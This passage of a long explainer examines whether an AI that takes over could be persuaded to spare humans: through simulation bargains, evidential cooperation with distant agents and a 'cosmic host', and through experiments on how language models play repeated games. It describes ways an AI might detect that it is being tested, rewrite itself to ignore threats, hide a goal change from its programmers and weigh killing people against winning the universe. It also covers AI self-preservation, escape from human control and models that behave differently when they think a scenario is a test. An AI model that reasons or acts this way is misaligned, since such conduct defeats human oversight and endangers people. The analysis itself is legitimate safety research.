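Soares asked why simulators would reward an AI for kindness to humans rather than for pursuing its own goals well or filling the universe with molecular corkscrews. In a 2007 comment on Nelson's blog, Michael Vassar similarly objected that an AI might discover that some other kind of simulation was more likely than the kind that rewards friendliness.

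As with rivals who would punish restraint, we can add the opposing reward to the other side. If s₂ is the probability of a simulator who pays r₂ for harming humans or ignoring them, sparing them pays when

s × r > s₂ × r₂ + q × c

Matolcsi thinks the first term is larger because the AI would consider who might want to simulate Earth at this moment. The obvious candidates are the descendants of humans and the AIs that replaced humans elsewhere, and he thinks the humans' descendants have at least as good a reason to do it. An AI might run such simulations to learn what sort of rivals it will meet in space. But it could learn this by watching, without rewarding anyone for killing humans, so its simulations would count as indifferent and wouldn't affect the comparison.

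Also unlike distant aliens, some of the people who might become simulators have announced what they would reward. Matolcsi says he wrote his post mainly to give a future AI this evidence, and he promises to spend a lot of his own resources on the scheme if he lives long enough to carry it out. This is modest evidence. *Karma Tests in Logical Counterfactual Simulations* (2025) extends the idea to strong and weak agents in general and advises readers to treat weaker people, countries and animals kindly. A critic of that proposal objected that an AI can learn little about how common a behaviour is in the universe from a few humans doing it, especially if the behaviour is odd and they do it to fool a superintelligence. This is a fair criticism of the wider proposal, which depends on what unknown civilisations do, but Matolcsi needs the evidence to hold only for civilisations very much like ours.

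### Telling a simulation from reality

Soares expects a superintelligence to know when it has reached the real world, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation that present-day humans could run. An AI could test for that computing power by solving problems that require enormous amounts of computation but whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring certain huge numbers. It could also make some very clever stock trades and see whether the market's reaction looked like it came from millions of real human brains.

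These tests would probably expose any simulation that an AI company could build today. They are less convincing against a civilisation with the resources of many galaxies, which could let life evolve on physical planets beneath a false sky. Matolcsi notes that simulators could also interfere with the AI's sensors or even its thinking, so that a test appeared to succeed when it hadn't. They could make the simulated humans look hopelessly ill-prepared, so an AI that estimated that humans had little chance of success couldn't be sure the simulators hadn't manipulated its estimate.

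An AI could instead demand more and more computation until the simulators ran out of resources. Someone raised this possibility with Nelson soon after he published his plan. Matolcsi's rules discourage it, because an AI that starts testing before it has committed itself loses the reward. This penalty matters only to an AI that already takes the possibility of a simulation seriously, but such an AI has good reason to commit first and investigate later.

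*Message to Any Future AI* tells the AI that it is probably in a test of its benevolence, made up of an unknown number of nested simulations. An AI that believed this would have reason to behave well even after it was told it had passed and was released, since the world outside might be another simulation. But each extra level adds an assumption, and the argument works only if the AI believes that the simulators at every level want the same thing.

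### Refusing threats

Nelson's plan depends partly on the threat of punishment, which Soares argues a superintelligence would ignore. Soares uses "threat" to mean a commitment to make somebody worse off unless they comply, even though doing so would also make the threatener worse off. Agents that give in to threats encourage others to threaten them, so Soares thinks a sensible agent refuses, even if the person making the threat seems mad enough to carry it out.

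One critic of Nelson suggested that, before first looking at the outside world, a rogue AI could rewrite itself so that it couldn't understand such threats. Another person in the discussion worked out when this would help the AI. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of finishing its calculation if it destroys humanity and a 90% chance if it doesn't. If it can't understand threats, it succeeds only in the real world, so the rewrite improves its chances when the probability that the world is real is above 91%. If s, the probability that it is in a simulation, is 0.001, the AI would rewrite itself. At that value of s, Nelson's threat protects humans only if sparing them lowers the AI's chance of finishing by less than about a tenth of a percentage point.

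Matolcsi avoids the problem by replacing the threat with an offer, such as ten planets, which an agent that refuses every threat can still accept. He says he would never destroy what an AI values, and that even an uncooperative AI should end up glad that somebody created it. Soares conceded that the payment could work, but maintained that the simulations added nothing. Matolcsi agreed that this may be true of an ideal reasoner, which would care only about the total payment, but he thinks the first AI to take over may reason more like a human and be impressed by the number of simulations.

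### What the AI has to want

Any offer has to include something the agent values, and a simulator's resources are outside the world the agent knows. Nelson's example was well chosen because an AI that wants the answer to a calculation gets it whether the computer is in the real world or in a simulation. A paperclip maker, however, may not count simulated paperclips as paperclips. If so, it would conclude that nothing it did in a simulation could matter, and act as though its world were real.

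This is why Matolcsi offers real planets. They would satisfy a machine that wants real paperclips wherever they are, but not one that cares only about the universe it can see, or whose goals concern the particular humans in front of it. He also acknowledges that some AIs might want things so horrible that no decent simulator could let them have ten planets. He would then look for a compromise, but he thinks there might not be one.

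An AI that mainly wants to survive looks easier to bargain with, so Matolcsi asks more of it. If it hands power to a successor that shares human values, the simulators guarantee its survival. If it only spares humans, they give it a 50% chance of survival, and if it harms them unnecessarily, at most a 25% chance. With s at 0.001, sparing humans would add at least 0.001 × 0.25, or 0.025 percentage points, to its chance of survival, in exchange for accepting whatever danger humans posed to it in the real world.

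That gain is a thousandth of the 25-point difference between the coin flip and the worst outcome, so even a slight risk that humans would switch the AI off could outweigh it. Handing over power is a much larger step. If the AI thought it had a 50% chance of being in a human-run simulation, it would hand over power rather than harm humans as long as handing it over lowered its chance of survival in the real world by less than 75 points. With s at 0.001, it would have to trust its successor almost completely.

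Such an AI also has the option to conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times, and give every copy a safe future. Keeping a copy running uses few resources, so this competes directly with the human offer. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how an AI would weigh the two, but he thinks it would still have reason to leave humans alive, because it would give up so little by doing so.

Nelson (2007), in *Things that could go wrong*, listed other AIs that his plan wouldn't deter. One might destroy the world before considering whether it was in a simulation. Another might reject the idea through faulty reasoning, or because its builders were sure their own world was real and had programmed it to believe the same. A third might have a goal of never letting anyone manipulate it, even when giving in would serve its other goals. Nelson thought the plan had a small chance of success but was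 worth pursuing given the stakes.

### How many people the bargain would save

Unlike most versions of the argument from unknown rivals, Matolcsi's offer concerns humans directly. He would give the AI the full ten planets for leaving people alone, less an amount proportional to the number killed during its takeover. The AI would still get two planets if it left some human population permanently alive and free, or if it killed everyone but ran their minds on a computer, provided that the copies had experiences like those of the originals. He would give it as many as ten more planets for improvements to Earth that the inhabitants didn't object to.

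These terms give an AI a reason to keep humanity going, but they hardly restrain it during the takeover. An AI that killed half of humanity would lose about five planets. If the killing raised its chance of winning the real universe by one in a billion, its expected gain would be 20 galaxies. Matolcsi acknowledges that his argument wouldn't stop an AI from using nuclear weapons if they brought it closer to control of the world. Simulators could set harsher deductions, but an AI in a race against humans or other AIs would still care most about winning.

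### The danger of thinking about simulators

Anyone who can imagine being in a simulation can also imagine a cruel simulator. Yudkowsky has warned that an AI that reasons about distant superintelligences could be blackmailed. It might work out what a simulated paperclip maker would do and conclude that something terrible will happen unless it immediately adopts paperclips as its goal and hides the change from its programmers. Nobody has to send the AI this threat, because it produces the threat itself by modelling the mind that would make it.

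Yudkowsky also warns that a detailed enough model of a hostile superintelligence might itself be a hostile superintelligence, which could manipulate or escape from the AI running it. He adds that a detailed model of an alien civilisation might contain conscious beings who could suffer. Since no known task requires an early AI to think about such things, he recommends building it so that it doesn't think about them at all.

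Paul Christiano replied that he found the idea of simulating a hostile superintelligence "really unconcerning". He added that AI safety researchers should not raise crazy-sounding worries without a much more solid case for them. Yudkowsky answered that he was imagining an AI whose designers had taught it not to use its enormous abilities, so a smaller but unrestrained mind inside it could be a serious danger.

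The advice conflicts with anthropic capture, because an AI that never thinks about simulators can't hope for a reward from them. The conflict is easy to resolve for an AI that humans still control, because its makers can give it instructions and correct its mistakes, so they have little to gain from exposing it to imaginary blackmailers. But they don't know whether they will keep control, and an AI that had learned to ignore simulators might go on ignoring them after it escaped. If it did start to think about them, it would have to consider every simulator it could imagine. Matolcsi hopes that it would think of humanity's descendants first, and bind itself to spare humans before it considered the others.

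## Cooperation with agents that can never be met

In an infinite universe, nearly every civilisation is too far away to punish a superintelligence, trade with it or learn that it exists. Such civilisations could give it a reason for restraint only if some of them think as it does. Its own choice is then evidence of what they choose, and it may care about the result. For example, a machine that wants paperclips to exist anywhere in the universe would want distant civilisations to make some.

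Oesterheld (2017) argued in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that when many agents reason alike, each can gain by giving weight to the others' goals, because doing so is evidence that they also give weight to its goals. This idea is now called evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL).

### Two agents

In one thought experiment, two agents will never meet or find out what the other did. Each can either keep 1 unit of what it wants or give the other agent 2 units of what that agent wants. Chi and Aldred (2024), in *Cooperating with aliens and AGIs*, start with these payoffs and a partner who is an exact copy. Exact copies reason the same way and make the same choice, so giving is better because each gets 2 units if both give and only 1 if both keep.

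Most partners are not copies. If the two choices have a correlation of 0.6, an agent might expect the other to give with a probability of 80% if it gives and 20% if it keeps. Giving is then worth 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, and keeping is worth 1 + 0.2 × 2, or 1.4, so an agent that follows evidential decision theory gives. With a correlation of 0.4, the probabilities would be 70% and 30%. Giving would then be worth 1.4 and keeping 1.6, so the agent would keep.

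The general rule resembles the deterrence condition. Let d now be the difference between the two probabilities, B the benefit of receiving a gift, and c the cost of making one. Giving pays when

d × B > c

With these payoffs, d must be greater than one half.

Causal decision theory gives no such reason to cooperate. Neither agent can affect the other, so a causal agent assigns the same probability p to receiving a gift whether it gives or keeps. Giving is then worth 2p and keeping is worth 2p + 1, so keeping is better by one unit whatever p is, even if the other agent is an exact copy.

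Philosophers disagree about which theory is right. In a survey that Oesterheld cites, about 30% took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20% took the other side. A causal agent could still commit today to cooperating with copies made of it tomorrow, because the commitment would cause the copies to cooperate. But the commitment would have no effect on civilisations whose thinking developed independently.

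A common objection to evidential reasoning involves a hypothetical gene that makes people likely both to chew gum and to die of throat abscesses. Of those with the gene, 89% die if they chew and 99% if they don't. Without the gene, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewing helps everybody, yet people who chew die far more often, because most of them carry the gene. An evidential agent apparently ought to avoid gum because chewing would be evidence that it has the gene.

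Oesterheld has two replies. First, the correlation in the gum case comes from a gene that influences the choice, while the correlation between similar agents comes from their shared reasoning, and some decision theories count only the second kind. Second, the people in the study presumably chewed gum because they felt like it, so someone who gives it up after reading the study and thinking about decision theory learns very little about whether they have the gene.

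The second reply is convincing, but it also limits what a superintelligence can infer from its own cooperation. If it helps strangers because of the argument for ECL, its cooperation is evidence only about agents that have considered that argument or a similar one. Oesterheld accepts this, and says that cooperating for such reasons gives no evidence about people who reject those reasons.

### Countless agents

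On Earth, we usually have better evidence of what other people will do than our own choices. Oesterheld therefore applies the idea that our choices are evidence of others' choices mainly to a universe so large that even very weak correlations add up. He supposes that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with us, but that a billion others are each 1% more likely to cooperate if we do. We should then expect 10 million more of them to cooperate if we do.

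He denies that this is a version of Pascal's mugging, which depends on a single enormous reward. Here a small probability applies separately to a vast number of agents, so a good result is likely as long as their decisions are mostly independent. The defence works if the estimate of 1% is sound. It doesn't help an agent that thinks the whole theory has only a small chance of being right.

The agent must also consider those who share its goals. Its cooperation is evidence that they too will spend their resources on strangers, which is a loss by its own standard. Chi and Aldred illustrate this with a million agents, of whom 10,000 want what you want and the rest want things you don't care about. Each can produce either $1 worth of what it values or $3 worth divided equally among the values of all the agents. Your choice makes each agent who shares your goals 0.2 percentage points more likely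 to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely.

If you keep your resources, you get $1, and your choice is evidence that about 20 more agents with your goals will do the same, for a total of $21. If you share, your choice is evidence that about 990 more agents with other goals will share too. Each will spend three cents on what you value, which adds up to $29.70. Small contributions from you and from those with your goals bring the total to about $30, so sharing is better.

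The result depends heavily on the second correlation:

| Added probability for agents with other goals | Value of keeping | Value of sharing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 points | $21 | $60 |
| 0.1 points | $21 | $30 |
| 0.05 points | $21 | $15 |
| 0.01 points | $21 | $4 |

Sharing stops being worthwhile when the correlation with agents who have other goals is about three times weaker than the correlation with those who have the same goals. The absolute strength hardly matters if there are enough agents. With both correlations a thousand times weaker and a thousand times as many agents, the totals would be the same. **In a large enough universe, the agent doesn't need strong correlations, but its correlation with strangers must not be too much weaker than its correlation with agents that share its goals.**

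In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that, on his model of decision-making, agents' decisions plausibly correlate far more with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. He thinks this gives humans and early AIs, and probably advanced superintelligences too, a reason to doubt that the argument for evidential cooperation should change what they do.

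This could happen because every paperclip maker deciding whether to share asks how many paperclips will result, while an agent that wants beautiful music asks something else and may reach a different answer. Oesterheld replies to a similar worry that a method such as evidential decision theory can be combined with any values. That makes some correlation between paperclip makers and music lovers likely, but it doesn't establish that the ratio is below three, or below whatever the limit would be in a more realistic model.

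Some correlations might be negative, so that one agent's cooperation would be evidence of another's defection. Oesterheld points out that negative correlations can't be as widespread as positive ones. If A always does the opposite of B, and B always does the opposite of C, then A and C always do the same, whereas any number of agents can all do the same as one another. An agent with no reason to think itself unusual should therefore give more weight to positive correlations.

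### Who receives the help

In an idealised case with perfect correlation, Oesterheld finds that an agent should help others whenever their total benefit exceeds what it could gain for itself. He recommends that all cooperating agents adopt the same compromise, a weighted sum of everyone's goals that favours nobody. A paperclip maker that followed this advice would make paperclips only when that was the most useful thing it could do for the whole group.

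The agent can't make an exception for itself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis, who decides that the rational policy is to cooperate unless your name is Dennis. Another player, Dana, would reason the same way and make an exception for Dana, so Dennis learns from his choice only that people tend to exempt themselves.

An agent can gain by helping another agent that can't help it in return. Chi and Aldred describe three agents with very similar ways of deciding. A can keep $1 or give B $4, B can keep $1 or give C $5, and C can keep $2 or give A $7. Only C can help A, and A can't help C. But A's choice to give is evidence that C gives too, so A can expect to gain by helping B.

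The example is less encouraging than it seems for humans, who may have nothing to offer a superintelligence, because B matters only as a member of the group of agents that reason alike. Oesterheld holds that helping other agents brings the benefit only if they also cooperate in this way. A creature that doesn't reason like this counts only if some of the cooperating agents care about it.

Agents in very different circumstances may not face recognisably the same decision. Finnveden's *Asymmetric ECL* suggests that general resolutions apply across different circumstances better than particular acts do, because it is fairly clear what another agent's equivalent resolution would be. For example, an agent might resolve to be more inclined to help the values of others with whom it plausibly correlates, or to avoid doing large damage to those values. Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation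 in large worlds* (2023) treats the choice of a compromise as a bargaining problem between agents who are uncertain about one another's values and situations.

None of this affects an agent that cares only about its own surroundings. For example, a machine that wants only to calculate decimals of pi on its own computers gains nothing if strangers calculate them elsewhere. A reader of *Cooperating with aliens and (distant) AGIs*, the forum version of Chi and Aldred's explainer, objected that many people don't care much about distant events. The reply conceded that this would limit the argument's practical importance.

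### The cosmic host

Bostrom's 2024 draft goes further and suggests there may be rules for the whole of existence. He uses the term "cosmic host" for the entity or entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale, and thinks a host probably exists. Its members might include the simulators and distant civilisations already discussed, beings in the other universes that some theories of cosmic inflation predict, and the powerful supernatural beings of some religions. Superintelligences that humans build might also become members.

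The host may care about regions it can't reach, and Bostrom describes how it could influence them. Suppose a member of the host controls a region where it could make paperclips, and a superintelligence on Earth wants paperclips everywhere. The member predicts how the superintelligence would behave, and makes the paperclips only if it expects the superintelligence to follow certain rules. The superintelligence works out that such an arrangement may exist, so it has a reason to follow the rules even though the two never exchange messages.

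Whereas ECL requires the two sides to think alike, the host's method requires one side to predict the other. This is difficult for a host that has never observed Earth, since it would have to infer from general principles what kinds of superintelligence arise and how each kind behaves. A superintelligence that followed causal decision theory would again see no reason to comply, because its conduct couldn't change a prediction the host had already made.

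The host would have common rules only if its members largely agreed. Bostrom allows that they may instead be in conflict or act independently. But advanced societies might move towards similar values, or members might coordinate by modelling one another. Even enemies can want the same rule, as when two countries at war both wish that somebody strong enough would force them to stop.

Bostrom thinks we would have both prudential and moral reasons to respect such rules. It would be prudent because the host's response may affect things we care about. It may be moral because the rules might be part of what morality is. We might also have a duty like the one guests owe their hosts, or the one a strong passenger owes to others in a sleeping compartment who want the window open. If there are moral truths independent of anyone's agreement, much older and wiser minds are more likely than we are to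 know them.

These moral reasons would not motivate an agent that has no moral goals. In an appendix, Bostrom expects superintelligences to follow cosmic norms to the extent that the reasons are prudential, but notes that where the reasons are moral, compliance may depend on whether the superintelligences are morally motivated.

### What an agent loses by learning

An agent's self-interested reasons to cooperate may weaken as it learns more. Bostrom compares an agent's ignorance to a "veil of ignorance", behind which selfish reasons come closer to the demands of morality. Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to turn out strong or weak. A rule that the strong must spare the weak would take 1 unit from it if it is strong and save it 10 if it is weak, so it expects to gain 4.5 units from the rule. Once it learns that it is strong, it expects to lose 1 unit instead.

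Learning about other agents' choices can also destroy the evidence on which ECL depends. In an example from Oesterheld, 20 players submit their choices by post. They can each add $2 to every other player's winnings or $5 to their own. Each gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. Cooperating is worthwhile for a player if it raises their estimate of each other player's chance of cooperating by at least 13.2 percentage points. Then a postal worker who is nearly always right tells every player that 18 of the other 19 will defect. A player's own choice now provides almost no new evidence about the others, so defecting is better. All the players hear similar news and reason in the same way, so nearly all defect.

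For a superintelligence, a good theory of how others think could have the same effect as the postal worker. It can never observe the most distant civilisations, so some of its ignorance may be permanent, but it might still work out what most of them choose without referring to its own choice. A comment on the forum post *Evidential cooperation in large worlds* notes that, oddly, learning a lot about the partner seems to be bad for ECL but helps in acausal trade, in which agents out of contact make something like a deal by modelling each other.

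An agent can protect itself against harmful knowledge by making a commitment in advance. Oesterheld describes a bet on a coin toss. If the coin lands tails, a perfect predictor asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 on average, but once the coin has landed tails, paying just loses $100. An "updateless" agent does what it would have committed to before it learned the result, so it pays. It also cooperates after hearing from the postal worker.

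An updateless superintelligence might therefore follow rules that it would have accepted if it had not known its own strength. But a superintelligence on Earth would probably know that it was stronger than humans by the time it could make any commitment. To protect humans for this reason, it would have to honour a commitment that it never had the chance to make. Oesterheld mentions arguments for doing so, but regards them as more complicated and not well established, and relies only on commitments that an agent makes before it learns the relevant information.

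### How much the argument assumes

A 2026 critique of the cosmic host, the same one that separates norms from domination, arranges its assumptions as a ladder on which each rung depends on those below:

1. Some form of rationality is a useful guide to how aliens and superintelligences think.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a very large scale, perhaps without contact.
3. They have stable preferences about the universe as a whole.
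4. Some of these preferences are morally binding on others, or others would be prudent to follow them.
5. A superintelligence can discover what they are.

The critique gives reasons to doubt every step of the argument. Human reasoning may be an accident of evolution on Earth, and other animals succeed with very different methods. Advanced civilisations may hibernate until the universe is cooler, withdraw into their own surroundings, or refuse on principle to interfere with anyone. Norms could develop through contact, through influence from a distance, or through agents modelling one another. Only modelling is possible among agents that can never interact, and the critique calls it the most speculative of the three.

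If each of the five assumptions had an even chance of being true given the ones before it, the probability that all five are true would be about 3%. A month's delay would lose a superintelligence only about one part in 60 billion of the galaxies it could reach, so 3% is more than enough to justify the delay. The number of assumptions is therefore a weaker objection than it looks. It matters more whether the rules they lead to would require the superintelligence to spare humans at all.

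The critique tentatively proposes some rules that cooperative agents might share. Such agents would keep an accurate picture of the world, give some weight to every being whose welfare matters, and put preventing extreme suffering first. They would also compromise with others in proportion to how closely their decisions were linked, and avoid actions that nobody can undo. Exterminating humanity would break at least two of these rules. But the rules are meant for agents that are already reflective and cooperative, so the list isn't evidence that other agents would accept them.

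Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, also expects norms to arise among agents that can only reason about one another. His 2023 essay *Acausal Normalcy* plays down strange bargains with particular distant minds and emphasises norms general enough for very many agents to arrive at independently. His main example is respect for boundaries, which seems a good candidate because nearly any agent has something it wants others to leave alone, and the rule is simple enough to occur to agents with very different goals.

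A rule about boundaries would protect humans if it gave them a claim to their bodies and their planet. But it might cover only agents able to take part in such reasoning, or only those strong enough to defend a boundary. Human states have respected one another's borders while seizing land from people they didn't recognise as having borders. Exploitation of the weak by the strong, which Goertzel expected, could also be a norm that many agents discovered independently.

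### Whether humans would be protected

ECL favours the goals of correlated agents, so it protects humans only if enough of those agents care about creatures like them. Suppose agents who want new superintelligences to spare their makers have 1% of the weight in the compromise, and the other agents are indifferent. Sparing humans is then worth a month's delay if the agents who want this value it at more than one part in 600 million of everything the superintelligence could do for them. On Ord's figures, that is as much as it could do for them with about 33 galaxies.

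Kind agents would disagree about whether that is a good exchange. Some would consider it monstrous to kill eight billion people for any number of galaxies. Others would want the greatest total happiness, and 33 galaxies could support far more happy beings than Earth. So caring about weaker creatures in general might count against those on Earth. Finnveden also says in *Implications of ECL* that the argument should make us care more about the "universe-wide values" of other people and evolved aliens. Wanting less suffering everywhere is such a value, but most people's wish to survive is not.

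The correlated agents may also be the wrong ones, because a superintelligence that has escaped its makers' control probably resembles others that have done the same. Bostrom suggests that if the host consists mostly of such machines and they tend to share one goal, it might prefer that humans fail to control their AI, since the result would be another machine with that goal. If the escaped machines instead have competing goals and want unlimited resources, he thinks the host may prefer that humans succeed, because human values are easier to satisfy. He also tentatively concludes that the host would dislike delays that made humans less likely to ever build a superintelligence.

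The 2026 critique considers a bargain in which humans create a superintelligence that respects cosmic norms, and the superintelligence preserves humans in return. This would require the superintelligence to see its treatment of its creators as evidence of how similar machines treat theirs. But a paperclip maker doesn't care how other machines treat their creators, and only evidence about something it wants could influence it.

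Civilisations that kept control of their AIs might make some paperclips, in the hope that this was evidence of machines elsewhere sparing the people who built them. This is Matolcsi's offer without the simulations. In the earlier calculation, where restraint took one ten-billionth of a machine's resources and 1% of civilisations kept control, each of those civilisations had to give up one part in 100 million of its resources. Without simulations, the amount also depends on how much better a machine's choice is as evidence about machines with its own goal than about civilisations run by their makers. If it is a thousand times better, the amount rises a thousandfold, to one part in 100,000, which those civilisations could spare. If it is 100 million times better, even giving up everything would not be enough.

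This version protects humans more directly than the others, because the civilisations cooperating with the machine would want beings like themselves to survive. It requires the escaped machine to use a non-causal decision theory, to want something that strangers can produce in places it will never see, and to reason similarly enough to those strangers. People have some control over the first two. Oesterheld recommends ensuring that future superintelligent AIs reason correctly about decision theory, and Chi and Aldred suggest that it may be important to make AIs cooperative towards other values even if they don't share ours. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which did some of the research on ECL, says in its *Overview* of the subject that ECL is outside its current priorities.

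## How present language models respond to the length of a game and to a possible observer

Fear of unknown rivals can restrain a superintelligence only if it cares about the distant future and the chance that somebody is watching. Nobody can test this on a superintelligence, but researchers have tested simpler versions on language models. They can tell a model how long a game is likely to last, or compare its behavior in runs where its output describes the situation as real with its behavior in runs where its output describes the situation as a test.

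### When a game may end after any round

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) entered language models in tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against ten fixed strategies, including Tit for Tat and grim trigger. The payoffs were the typical ones described earlier. Each match had a fixed probability of ending after every round. The models knew this probability and were told to maximise their total score. Each tournament had five phases, and the types of player that scored best got more copies in the next phase.

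Two of the three settings met the condition for stable cooperation with these payoffs, a chance of at least one half that there will be another round:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Average number of rounds | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 10 | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 4 | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 1.3 | 2% | 96% |

Google's Gemini did roughly what the theory recommends. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini hardly reacted to the first change, and cooperated more when further rounds were very unlikely. By the third phase of the shortest games, the other players had eliminated it. Two older models showed a similar contrast. Between the 10% and 25% settings, Gemini 1.5 Flash's cooperation rate fell from 63% to 47%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's stayed at about 80%.

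The 96% probably overstates GPT-4o mini's generosity. Three quarters of the matches in that tournament ended after a single round, so most of its moves were opening moves, made before its opponent could have defected. It still ignored an obvious reason to defect that most of the human players in Dal Bó and Fréchette's data did not ignore.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and the mix of opponents changed differently each time. Gemini's drop from 85% to 77% could therefore be partly due to chance or to the mix of opponents. The drop to 2% is too large to explain this way.

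### What the models gave as their reasons

The models had to write a short explanation before each move, and Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. In the shortest games, Gemini mentioned the length of the match in 146 of 148 sampled explanations and cooperated in one of them. GPT-4o mini mentioned it in three of ten and cooperated in all ten. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini acknowledged the 75% chance that the game would end but recommended cooperation because it might build trust.

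In the 25% games, Gemini cooperated in 63% of the sampled moves where it mentioned the horizon and in 82% of those where it didn't. In the longest games, mentioning the horizon made almost no difference. This is what one would expect if the model used the probability of an early end in its reasoning, since an early end is a reason not to cooperate only when it is likely.

In the shortest games, Gemini only once mentioned the horizon and still cooperated. It had miscalculated the average length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.3, and concluded that a reputation for cooperation was worth having. Payne and Alloui-Cros take such errors as evidence that the written reasoning produces the move rather than just accompanying it. Changing the number in the explanation and checking whether the move changed too would have been a stronger test.

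### When the last round is known

In some other experiments, the models knew which round would be the last, so backward induction implied that they should defect in every round. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play ten-round games. After a partner defected once, GPT-4 never cooperated again, even though the partner cooperated in every later round. When the researchers told it in advance that the partner would do this, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. When they told it that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it resumed cooperating in the third round.

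Akata and colleagues didn't vary the number of rounds, so their experiment can't show how a model reacts to the length of a game. It does show that one sentence about the other player can change a model's behavior considerably, but a superintelligence would have no such sentence about an unknown rival.

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 newer models on 38 games. In the cooperation games that lasted ten rounds, the instructions stated the number, and three kinds of behaviour appeared:

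| Model | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% cooperated | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 3% | below 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54% through round nine, after which it always defected. Its explanations mentioned trust and reputation until the last round, when they mentioned strategy and defection instead. Affonso compares this to the calculating player in the model of Kreps and colleagues. This pattern should worry anyone who relies on a superintelligence's prudence to protect humans.

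Anthropic's Claude models look more reassuring. People in such experiments usually cooperate in only 10–20% of last rounds, but the Claude models often mentioned fairness and mutual benefit even in last rounds. Affonso suggests they may treat cooperation as a final goal, but he accepts that they may simply not be inclined to use backward induction.

Affonso's own figures support the simpler explanation, that the model may have been copying its opponent in the last round as it had in every other. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its opponent defected. If about six in ten of its opponents cooperated in round nine, this pattern alone would produce the 57%. The individual percentages are rough, because Affonso ran only one trial of the strongest models for each combination of game and opponent.

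Relatively small models seem to react more to how a game is described than to their position in it. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), a model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) cooperated more when the game had no fixed end than when it did. Models smaller than that cooperated about as much either way, and none defected specifically in the last round. The paper's explanation is that the larger model had learned to associate open-ended games with cooperation and did not reason backwards from the end.

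*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) had language models play 15-round games without telling them the number of rounds, and cooperation stayed around 89–95% to the end. The first version of the paper judged this by the standard for games with a known last round. The corrected version says that this standard doesn't apply, because cooperation is reasonable for players who expect the game to go on.

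### Deadlines and threats in a simulated crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested models with higher simulated stakes than points in a prisoner's dilemma. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crises, nine of them open-ended and twelve with a deadline. GPT-5.2 was passive in the open-ended games and lost all of them against the other models. Under a deadline, it escalated sharply, sometimes to strategic nuclear weapons, and won 75% of its games. Claude won every open-ended game against the other models but only a third of those with a deadline.

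This fits the idea that a short horizon can make an agent more dangerous, at least when it expects to lose at the end. But the scenarios also differed in what was at stake, so the deadline may not be the only cause, and 21 games is a very small sample.

Payne's results on threats are more directly relevant to deterrence. Threats led the other side to escalate more often than to comply, and conflict moved faster when both sides found each other's threats credible. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. These were contests between equals with everything to lose, and a superintelligence facing a far stronger rival might behave differently. Still, the results give some reason to doubt that threats would produce restraint.

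### A long future with or without a reputation

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, looked at what makes selfish play cooperative. They told six models to maximise their own points in four games in which each player gains by exploiting the others. In a single round, every model except the older GPT-4o almost always defected. The researchers then tried several changes to the games, and measured the results on a scale where 0 is the payoff if everybody defects and 1 the payoff if everybody cooperates:

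| Version of the game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| One round | 0.07 |
| Repeated with the same partner | 0.59 |
| New partner each round, with the partner's record | 0.32 |
| New partner each round, with a fuller record | 0.23 |
| Enforceable contracts between players | 0.80 |

The models justified most of these moves by their own interest, so prudence alone produced a good deal of cooperation. Prudence worked much less well when partners changed and each player had to judge a stranger by its record. Future partners who might inspect a superintelligence's past would be in the same position as these players.

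The fuller record included what a partner's earlier partners had done. In theory this should help, since it lets a player tell an unprovoked defection from a justified punishment, but the models cooperated less when they had it. They also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no history. Some old civilisations may judge records better than these models do, but the experiment gives no support to the assumption that a clean record will earn a good reception.

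Varying the chance of another round between 70% and 90% made no difference to cooperation between fixed partners in the prisoner's dilemma. This isn't necessarily a failure by the models, because that whole range is above 50%, the theoretical threshold for sustaining cooperation with the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues used. The earlier tournaments included a 75% chance of ending, which left a 25% chance of another round, below that threshold.

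*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studied games in which an agent helps one player and may later receive help from another. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, consistently defected even when the game had no end, if nobody could learn how they had treated others. When the agents could gossip publicly about one another, every model cooperated at least some of the time. Fox's point that instrumental benevolence depends on monitoring seems to apply to these models too.

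More memory doesn't always help models cooperate, however. *The Memory Curse* (2026) gave seven models a 99% chance of another round with the same partners and asked them to aim for long-term rewards. Its main claim is that remembering more past rounds weakened their intention to cooperate. A superintelligence would probably use a long history better than these models do, but it would also remember more grievances.

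### When a model says that it is in a test

The researcher is the closest thing to a simulator in these experiments, because a test is an artificial world in which the researcher can see everything the model does. The model may suspect both facts. Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic Misalignment* compared how a model behaved when it called the scenario real with how it behaved when it called the scenario a test.

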